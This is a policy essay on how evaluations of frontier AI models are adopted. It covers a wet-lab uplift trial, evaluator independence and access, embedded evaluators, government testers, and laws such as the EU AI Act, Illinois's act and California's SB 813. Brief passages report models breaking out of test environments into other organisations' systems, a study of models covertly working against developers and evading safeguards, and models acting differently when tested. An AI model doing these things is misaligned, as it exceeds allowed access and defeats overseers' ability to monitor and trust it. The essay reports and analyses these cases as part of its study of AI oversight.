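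The comparison group is as important as the laboratory. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes Martin Casado, a partner at an investment firm, who argued against new rules for AI until people understand its marginal risks, meaning those it adds to the risks of existing computer systems. A benchmark score seldom shows marginal risk, because a model can do well on questions that a novice could have answered with a search engine. Hong and colleagues measured how much AI helped beyond what the internet already offered, which is close to what Casado asked for.

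So few people finished that Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Whether the official should add safeguards depends on how large an increase the official had planned to act on. If only a threefold increase would justify new safeguards, the estimate is a fairly strong argument against them. If a doubling would be enough, the trial is inconclusive, because 2 is well inside the range.

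The official would also need a risk model to estimate danger from laboratory success. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives a rough one. Forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is an informed guess, and participants in the same project had expected far more people to succeed in the trial than did. Their forecasts of biological risk did move closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, though it's hard to say which had more effect.

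The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, and Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, so AI may well have helped them get further without helping them finish. The trial also supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. It tested novices, so it can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

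The trial is an even poorer guide to newer models. Participants used models from mid-2025, and the results came out in February 2026, six months after the laboratory work ended. More than a year after the trial, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which it treats as if it had passed the CB-1 threshold. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. An official who cited the trial in December 2026 as proof that AI doesn't help novices would be relying on good evidence about models that the leading developers had already replaced.

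Fitting tests to decisions is difficult because the most relevant evidence takes the longest to collect and the models keep changing. A developer can run a benchmark on a new model in the week of its release. A sensible compromise would be to run quick tests on every model and occasional trials to find out how the quick scores relate to success in a laboratory. That would take several trials, with models of different ability, because a single trial from 2025 can't show how laboratory success rises with benchmark scores.

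### Whether aiming for action makes evaluators advocates

One objection to Wei's phrase about activating policymakers is that evaluators who choose which capabilities to test by how likely the results are to prompt action will tend to publish alarming results. Officials won't see the duller findings that would put those results in proportion, so they could get the wrong overall picture even if every result is accurate. The whole field could also lose political support. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, attributes part of that support to evaluations' "air of scientific neutrality", which evaluators would lose if they became known as campaigners.

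The reply is that choosing a question is different from choosing its answer. An evaluator and an official can agree beforehand which results would justify stronger safeguards and which would justify leaving things alone, and the evaluator can publish either way. Hong and colleagues came close to this. Fears about AI and biological weapons prompted their trial, and they published a main result that gave those fears little support. Tests that ignore officials aren't neutral either, since they usually reflect the priorities of developers. (Whether evaluators have a financial interest in the answer is a separate problem.)

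The reply works less well for how evaluators present their results. Someone who wanted to prompt action could truthfully lead with the 21 steps at which the AI group was ahead, and someone who wanted to reassure readers could lead with 5.2% against 6.6%. Leading with the measure registered in advance removes much of this freedom. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's summary for general readers, leads with that measure and then mentions the positive trend.

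Wei's advice to point officials towards policies is harder to defend, because a laboratory trial can't show that export controls are a good idea. Evaluators could instead list several options, including doing nothing, state which results would favour each, and leave the choice to the official.

Even a neutral evaluator who worked only on the questions decision-makers bring would miss some that matter to them. Few ministers would have thought to ask whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, yet the answer affects how much ministers should trust every reassuring result. Much of the influence of research on government comes from changing how officials think, and some of it comes from findings they never requested. Evaluators need to keep part of their time for questions that officials haven't asked, even though they can't say in advance which decision the answers will serve.

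## The view that acceptance depends on who does the testing

Some supporters of evaluations conclude that decision-makers mostly judge the tester, and that a developer's own results won't win them over however careful the method or clear the summary. A minister who can't check a virology score can still ask who ran the test, who paid for it, and whether the testers were free to publish a bad result. Similarly, a house buyer who can't tell a good structural survey from a poor one would still want to know if the surveyor worked for the seller.

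It is sensible to consider who ran a test when judging its results. Testers make many small choices, such as how to word a prompt, how many attempts to allow and which results to put in the summary. Readers see hardly any of these choices, and a developer that hopes to release a model next month has an interest in every one. Its staff may not favor their own model, but a minister can't tell whether they did, or how far to discount the score if so. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Andersen presumably knew how to audit, so better technique would not have saved the pensions that Enron's collapse wiped out, but an auditor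 with less to lose might have.

Recent disputes suggest that acceptance of AI evaluations does depend on who runs them. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other critics questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Trust was also the problem when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies for reporting this but points out that no outsider could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. Anthropic and OpenAI then promised to bring outside evaluators into their offices.

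None of this is strong evidence about ministers. A critic who dislikes a finding will attack whatever is easiest to attack, and might have found fault with any tester. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in 2026, the results from the government's own testers seem to have had little effect on the decision, so a trusted tester is evidently not enough for acceptance, though it may be necessary.

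### What an outsider has to be given

Outside evaluators are at a disadvantage because they know far less about a model than the people who built it. An independent tester who sees too little can make a mistake in good faith, and the tester's reputation will then make people more likely to believe it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what an evaluator needs into access to the model, information about it, and time.

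An evaluator with black-box access can send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. White-box access lets the evaluator examine all the internals and retrain the model.

When the public version of a model refuses a question about growing a virus, an evaluator can't tell whether the model is unable to answer or its safeguards blocked the answer. Testing a version with the safeguards removed, which CAISI often gets, can settle this without the developer revealing the model's internals. With deeper access, evaluators can also use word probabilities to make scores less noisy and retrain the model, which can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss.

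Information includes what the model learned from, which safeguards the public version will have, and what the developer's own tests found. Evaluators who know these things can look for blind spots in the developer's work and check its claims. Time lets them design tests for the particular model, fix faults in their software and run everything again. Charnock and colleagues combine the first two needs into three levels:

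| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates, or new models that pose low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the evaluation's results |

Charnock and colleagues designed the levels to define "appropriate" access, which the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for but does not specify. The last entry in the table is more demanding than it looks, because many of the evaluations that chief executives ought to rely on for a release would require AL3. Charnock and colleagues find that outside evaluators often get only black-box access.

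Developers have reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or ways around a model's safeguards, or carry knowledge from one company to its rival, and supervising visitors takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and a staff member to coordinate the visit.

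Evaluators need some secrecy too. Position papers seldom dwell on this, but *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without it, people can't fully trust an evaluator's independence or its results. A developer that sees the questions could train its next model on them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, therefore keeps one set of questions to itself and compares models' scores on it with their scores on the rest. It gives developers summary figures so they can't pick out individual tasks to work on.

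### Four days instead of twenty

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, has tried to turn these needs into a minimum standard, AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has described how it applies the main conditions. The evaluator must have enough access and resources, and must state publicly where either fell short. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and no payment may depend on the findings. The evaluator chooses the methods and writes the conclusions. The developer can read the report before publication and ask to remove confidential business information, but can't remove a result because it is unflattering. Evaluators also answer a list of questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest, which lets readers compare evaluations.

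SecureBio's answers for GPT-6 Astra show how far practice can fall below the standard. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, then received only four days. In its disclosure, SecureBio notes that, under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

OpenAI is not unusual in this. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators mostly have to use tests they have already built. A chief executive with a specific question about the new model, such as whether it can help with one difficult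 laboratory step, probably won't get an answer from those tests.

AEF-1 worked as a disclosure rule. Readers know about the four days because SecureBio reported them, so they can trust the results somewhat less. But the standard gave SecureBio no way to get the other sixteen days. An evaluator can refuse to work on such terms, but the developer can then release the model without that evaluator's test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

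Developers also retain considerable discretion over whether to use outside assessors at all. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise, but it recommends them only "where appropriate". A minister may reasonably wonder whether a developer would judge an assessment appropriate if it expected unfavourable results.

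### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluation is the most ambitious attempt so far to give outsiders enough access. The evaluators work inside the developer with access similar to an employee's, so they can follow a model's development instead of first seeing it a week before release. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the first such arrangement on 18 September. Evaluators from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and be able to speak directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

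Accenture also has a commercial relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One of its conditions is that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. If Accenture's other work for Anthropic is significant, the arrangement does not meet that condition.

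The resemblance to Andersen and Enron is uncomfortable, though it doesn't show how Faculty's staff will behave. Accenture has many other clients and could survive losing Anthropic more easily than a small nonprofit could survive losing its main source of work, but it would be risking two contracts with Anthropic rather than one. AFP reports that Anthropic is paying for the evaluation directly because the work is urgent, but thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, which is close to conceding the point about independence.

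OpenAI chose evaluators with better claims to independence but gave them less access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and in November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes Apollo's terms. A team of six will spend four months investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. The team will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, far more than outside evaluators usually see.

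Apollo can't publish anything based only on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. If employees without prior approval contact Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations really seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

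The limits on conversation matter because employees often know where the problems are. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, colleagues who heard the employees' account may hesitate to tell evaluators anything.

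Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome OpenAI's programme but recognise that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems fair. Four months with training data is a great improvement on four days with a finished model, and OpenAI doesn't need to confirm a finding that Apollo can establish independently.

### Who is independent enough?

METR has been unusually open about its ties to AI companies. It takes no payment from them or their staff, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that it relies on donations. But in a report quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that access to unreleased models and free use of AI products encourage "a cordial relationship" with the companies. It also disclosed that it works in a research centre that hosts some developers' staff, and that some people involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with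 AI company employees.

Donations may replace one conflict of interest with another, since a donor can own part of a developer. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's members are closely tied to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and people who move between employers. An evaluator might feel some pressure if its donors would lose money on a damning report, even if no donor mentioned it. Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1 for not requiring donors to disclose such stakes.

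The AEF-1 checklist has other gaps concerning jobs. It covers whether evaluators currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they used to or soon might. One member of METR's team assessing Anthropic was discussing a job there, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about current employment. Bak-Coleman appears to have learned of these discussions from METR's own disclosures, which went further than the question required. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

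Conflicts of interest can also make an evaluator too harsh. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but Bak-Coleman points out that its rule against control by a developer covers only the developer being evaluated. Nothing in the announcements suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, though OpenAI's chief executive could still easily use the investment as an excuse to ignore a bad report.

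The usual defence is that nobody could do the work under stricter conflict-of-interest rules. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, thinks that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. Much of what anyone knows about the largest models comes from working at the companies that train them. A government that barred everyone with a former colleague at a developer might get evaluators whom everybody trusted but who missed the most important problems.

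This is a good reason not to exclude people, but it hardly counts against asking them more questions, since evaluators would lose no expertise under a 48-month disclosure rule. Bak-Coleman also cites the rules of two American heart associations, whose guideline panels may include experts with ties to a company that makes a competing product. Those experts can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations their ties affect. AI evaluators could do something similar by letting a former OpenAI employee help design a test of an OpenAI model while someone else decides what the results mean. A very small organisation might struggle to find a second person, though it could bring in someone from a university.

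Fuller disclosure can make a tester look worse. A minister who compares METR's long list of ties with Accenture's silence could easily conclude that METR has the bigger problem. Disclosure helps decision-makers compare testers only if every tester has to answer the same questions, which is a good reason to repair AEF-1 rather than abandon it.

### Government testers

Government testers can avoid most of these problems because they depend on politicians, not developers, for money. They still depend on developers for access.

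In April 2026 the White House asked the new director of CAISI, the US AI testing body, to resign after a few days in the job. The director was a former Anthropic researcher. In June, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out an executive order. It continued to test models internally. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan in October to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

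In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two former officials who said the centre's staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent head. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. AP's sources were anonymous, and the story gives no example of a changed result. But when a testing body stops publishing, outsiders lose their best chance of noticing such a change.

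Others told AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They may well be right, and this complicates the idea of independence, because a presidential adviser may rely more readily on testers who work nearby and answer to the same person. A member of Congress from the other party, a foreign government or a hospital manager will probably rely on them less, so the move could reduce adoption almost everywhere outside the White House.

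The UK AI Security Institute illustrates a different weakness in this view. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) calls it a trusted evaluator with immense technical expertise, but in April 2026 the institute could not properly test whether the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. OpenAI said its outside red-teamers had confirmed that the safeguards blocked the serious cyber misuse they had verified. Even a British minister who trusted the institute completely would have had to rely on OpenAI's word about the version about to be released to the public.

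### A clearinghouse for evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes changing who chooses the evaluator. Carmakers, toy manufacturers and drug companies can't simply certify their own products as safe, but an AI developer either tests its own model or selects the organisation that does. Under the proposal, Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to oversee AI auditing firms. The clearinghouse would accredit the firms against minimum standards, fund them with fees from developers who opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit.

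Federal agencies could do the testing themselves, but the federation expects recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken the agencies' independence and expertise. It would rather have the government supervise private auditors.

Assigning evaluators to developers is the most valuable part of the federation's plan. Evaluators now know that a developer may not invite them back after a harsh report, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address that pressure. If the clearinghouse decided who tested the next model, the developer couldn't favor lenient evaluators or drop severe ones. Pooled fees would also help, because no auditor would depend on a particular client. Koivula and Tlaie describe an early precedent in Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. Because the association insured the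 boilers, it had a strong reason to find defects. AI evaluators under the federation's plan wouldn't share the cost of a failure, so the clearinghouse would need another way to punish careless work, such as withdrawing accreditation.

The clearinghouse would also have to draw on the same few dozen organisations. Assigning them neutrally does little good if they share donors, offices and former colleagues, at least until steady fees attract new firms. If the government oversaw the clearinghouse, a White House that can stop CAISI from publishing might also put pressure on the body that accredits and assigns all the other testers, unless Congress protected it.

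The weakest point is that the fees are optional, so a developer that disliked its assigned auditor could leave and hire a consulting firm of its own choice. It could still claim to have honoured the pledge that six AI companies signed in September 2026 to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Accreditation alone would not give an auditor 20 days or a look at the training data. Kokotajlo thinks the balance of power will change only when the law requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be.

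## The view that laws and purchasing rules bring adoption

A fourth view of adoption centres on Kokotajlo's remedy, a legal duty to test. Its supporters think organisations evaluate AI systems routinely when a regulator can fine them, a customer can refuse to buy or an insurer can refuse cover. Persuasion may get organisations to start testing, but supporters expect them to stop once it becomes expensive.

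Suppose an outside evaluator convinces the chief executive in the virology example that every new model should get a month of independent testing. A year later, a rival is about to release a similar model after four days of testing. Waiting now means losing customers, and the chief executive has to defend the delay to a board that never met the evaluator. The next chief executive may not believe in the testing. If the law makes both companies wait a month, neither can get ahead by testing for less time, and a change of chief executive matters much less.

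Some developers now ask for such rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators, traces how Anthropic changed its position. In 2024 the company expected the law to eventually require third-party testing, but thought it wasn't yet obvious what standards to test against. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted qualified third parties to test every model above a certain size for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Amodei compared this to aviation regulation and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that fell short. Large developers' support for a rule doesn't prove that the rule is good, because they can afford compliance more easily than small competitors can.

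Supporters of mandates still have to persuade legislators. The Illinois House voted 110 to 0 for yearly outside audits of large AI developers, but California's legislature had considered several bills with audit requirements by July 2026 and enacted none of those requirements. Supporters would answer that they need to persuade legislators only once, while an evaluator without a mandate has to make the case again before each release.

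### What the rules require

The laws that governments had passed by December 2026 require much less outside testing than this argument calls for.

| Law | What is mandatory | What is voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, and must give the European Commission information and access on request | Signing the Code of Practice, which expects developers to use outside evaluators |
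| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | From 2028, large developers must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance | Letting an outside evaluator test a model |
| California SB 813 | The state must set criteria for expert AI auditors by 1 January 2028 | Applying to become one of these auditors, or hiring one |
| California AB 1405 | From 2029, auditors must register and follow rules on independence | Having an audit, unless another law requires it |

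The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, offered in the EU by companies based anywhere. If a model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning serious harm on a large scale, Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate it, partly by trying to make it misbehave. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

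Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can also commission independent evaluations, with access to source code. The developer would then not choose its own tester, which is what the Federation of American Scientists wants its clearinghouse to achieve. The powers are four months old, so it is too early to know how often the office will use them.

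The expectation that developers hire outside evaluators comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), not from the Act itself. Independent experts drafted the Code to give developers one way of meeting the Act's obligations, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. A developer is exempt if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts.

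The second exception could be a large one. Only a few dozen organisations do this work, and a developer that starts looking three weeks before a release may find them all busy. The size of the exception depends largely on whether the AI Office accepts such a late search as a reasonable effort. The Code also calls for adequate access for evaluators, for example to a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

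The experts who led the drafting of the Code call it a "voluntary tool" in a statement on a site run by the Future of Life Institute. But a developer that doesn't sign must still find another way to satisfy the Commission that it meets the Act's obligations. Signing saves it from devising and defending its own method, so the Code has more force than an ordinary promise.

Illinois has gone further than other US states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the main duties in the act, which the governor signed in July. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework that includes its capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, and the safeguards it will apply. It must also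 hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the act.

This kind of audit checks a developer's procedures, whereas an evaluation tests the model. In the virology example, the auditor would check whether the developer had published its thresholds and followed its own procedure after the 60% score. The auditor would not have to repeat the test or decide whether 60% was too high. When a developer releases a model, it must report how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can report that they weren't involved at all. NPR reported in September 2026 that no law mandates third-party evaluations. That is true of tests of the models themselves, but not if "evaluation" includes checking a company's procedures, as the Illinois audits do.

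The Illinois penalties are also small. A developer that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The smallest companies the audit rule covers have $500 million in annual revenue, so $1 million is 0.2% of what they take in each year. For the leading developers, the share is far smaller. A company that thinks an audit could seriously threaten a release could decide to skip the audit and pay the penalty.

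California's two laws, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, impose duties on auditors and on the state but none on developers. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides for independent verification organisations, which are auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. Applicants have to submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The organisations can accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the findings. Under section 8898.4, nobody has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit to release a model. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, accurately calls the arrangement a "voluntary flexible framework".

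Developers may still have a reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit under the state's standards relevant to the case, though not conclusive. An early version gave developers much more protection. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. That would have given developers a strong incentive to seek certification, probably from the most lenient certifier.

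AB 1405 regulates the auditors more closely. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" audit from 2029 must register with the state. Auditors cannot review their own work, or take on a company if another interest in it would be likely to impair their judgement. Their staff cannot negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or audit work they were responsible for there in the previous 12 months. The rule on job negotiations addresses a gap in AEF-1, since it would have kept the METR team member who was discussing a job at Anthropic off a covered audit of that company. Legislators dropped an earlier ban on joining a company within a year of auditing it. Covered audits examine the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so the rules probably would not apply to an ordinary test of what a model can do. Licensed accountants can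 follow their own profession's rules instead.

### Promises without penalties

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document that President Trump unveiled after meeting AI company leaders. They promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions and values, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. NPR reported that the steps were voluntary and that the document signalled no government regulation for now. A company could meet the commitment on evaluators by choosing a single organisation and allowing it four days for the assessment.

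NPR also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they were expanding their work with outside evaluators. The pledge may therefore have changed little for those two companies.

The US government's own assessment scheme is voluntary too, and MLex (2026) reports criticism of the Trump administration for keeping its details private.

These promises may still help bring about stronger rules. A developer that has publicly accepted the principle of outside testing will find it harder to tell a legislature that such testing is unnecessary. Several developers were already publishing safety frameworks before Illinois required it, which gave legislators a working practice to write into law. This benefit is slower and less certain than what the promises seem to offer, and it depends on legislators passing those rules.

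### When the customer asks for results

Buyers can insist on evidence without a new law. The US government buys a great deal of software, and its General Services Administration (GSA) has an agreement with CAISI to test AI before agencies use it. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes the plan, which supports USAi, a platform where federal agencies can experiment with different models. CAISI will help the GSA select and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal workflows. The two also plan to produce guidelines and checklists that other agencies can adopt.

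An agency might want an AI system to help staff process benefit claims. Help with benchmarks could stop it from choosing a model because of a mathematics score. A trial in the agency's own workflow could then show whether the model saves time once staff have checked its answers. A checklist would be the simplest part of the plan but may do the most for adoption, because an official with no training in AI could use it to ask every supplier for the same evidence, and the official's successor would probably do the same. However, no agency has to use the checklists, and the announcement that FedScoop describes gives no results from the work.

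A contract could oblige suppliers to accept evaluation. The GSA has published a draft clause that would give the government the right to evaluate the AI systems it buys on bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing. The clause shows a drawback of relying on purchasing power. The customer decides what to test, so a government can use the same contract to look for politics it dislikes as well as for unsafe behaviour. The GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about its current evaluation practices or whether it would publish its assessments.

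There is less evidence about private companies. CIO Dive reported in September 2026 that many businesses already have outside vendors audit their AI systems voluntarily, but gave no figures. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) cites a 2024 KPMG survey of more than 1,800 companies, in which 91% of business leaders called regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical use of AI. But business leaders can approve of audits in a survey without committing to anything, and KPMG is an accounting firm that sells audits. A count of purchases that companies cancelled because of a test result would be much better evidence. The product staff whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed in 2024 seldom based major decisions on benchmark scores, so buyers may not act on results as often as they praise audits.

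Mandates on developers may change what buyers ask for. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the Illinois act will reshape contracts with AI suppliers and the checks that businesses make before buying. That seems plausible, because developers will have to publish redacted audit reports, and purchasing departments can easily add these to the documents they request. A hospital manager could learn from the report whether the developer follows its plan for catastrophic risks, but not whether the system summarises patient notes correctly.

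Insurers could be more demanding than customers, since they pay when something goes wrong. The German boiler association inspected carefully for this reason. Its example shows that insurance can lead to testing, but not that companies insuring AI ask for evaluation results. An insurer that can't judge a model also has easier options than testing it, such as charging every client more or excluding AI from the policy, and neither would give clients much reason to run evaluations.

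### Mandates before standards

Business groups in California argue that requiring audits by law is useless or even harmful until there are competent auditors and agreed standards for them to apply. In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce, the technology association TechNet and two other groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". The Business Software Alliance said the field lacked comprehensive standards for audits, a framework for auditors' professional conduct, and enough resources to do the work. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) summarises the opponents' prediction that premature audits would be costly and inconsistent, and could damage trust in both AI and auditing.

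The argument for putting rigour first also applies to law, and it is not made only by companies that would rather avoid audits. The California Board of Accountancy, which licenses the state's accountants, warned that the 2025 version of AB 1405 would probably lead to inconsistencies in who performed audits and how they did them. If two auditors can examine the same developer and reach opposite conclusions because they used different methods, an official who has to act on an audit will learn little from it.

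TechNet adds that states may adopt conflicting requirements. Ohio and Connecticut have their own proposals for verifying AI systems, and a developer could have to satisfy several sets of "best practices" without becoming any safer. So far the large states have fairly similar rules. Levi and colleagues note that California, New York and Illinois use the same revenue threshold and nearly the same computing threshold, although Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and California gives them 15 days. Legislators quoted in WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) estimate that these three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, so where their rules agree, developers may find it simplest to follow them everywhere.

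Supporters of mandates reply that auditors appear when the law creates work for them. In 2021 New York City required audits of automated hiring tools, and the Assembly committee credits that law with much of the growth in AI auditing firms, including Holistic AI and Babl. Daniel Didech, the Illinois act's House sponsor, makes a similar point in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. He was satisfied that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the audits.

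The New York example supports the claim that mandates create auditors, but not that the audits are good or that employers change their hiring because of them. Firms that can check a hiring tool for discrimination can't necessarily judge whether a model would help someone grow a virus. Accountants may be well suited to the Illinois audits, which mostly concern a company's procedures. A law that required outsiders to test the models themselves would run into the shortage of qualified auditors much sooner.

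The timing of the laws is a better answer to the business groups. Illinois legislators moved the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028, which gives auditors more time to hire and developers more time to prepare. California is setting criteria for auditors before it requires anyone to use an auditor, which is nearly the order its critics recommended. The Business Software Alliance still told MLex that the state was moving too quickly and should build on national and international standards. SB 813 instructs the state to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable, so the objection about standards looks weaker against the final law than against the earlier drafts.

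If lawmakers wait for the auditing profession to mature before requiring audits, few firms will train auditors, because no customer will have to buy their work. A mandate that takes effect in a year or two gives firms a reason to start, but only if they believe the date will hold. MLex reports that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July, would require third-party audits nationally and override similar new state duties. The bill had not advanced by September, but a firm deciding whether to hire auditors for Illinois has to consider that Congress might replace the state's rules.

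### Box-ticking

A law or contract can make people obtain evaluation results without making them use the results. Even a competent auditor can end up checking paperwork. Under the Illinois act, developers write their own frameworks, so a developer could set a very high threshold for concern, follow its procedure exactly and receive a good audit. Its safety staff might then spend their time producing documents for the auditor instead of looking for problems nobody has listed. Similarly, a purchasing official who has to confirm that a supplier has provided benchmark results can tick the box without reading them.

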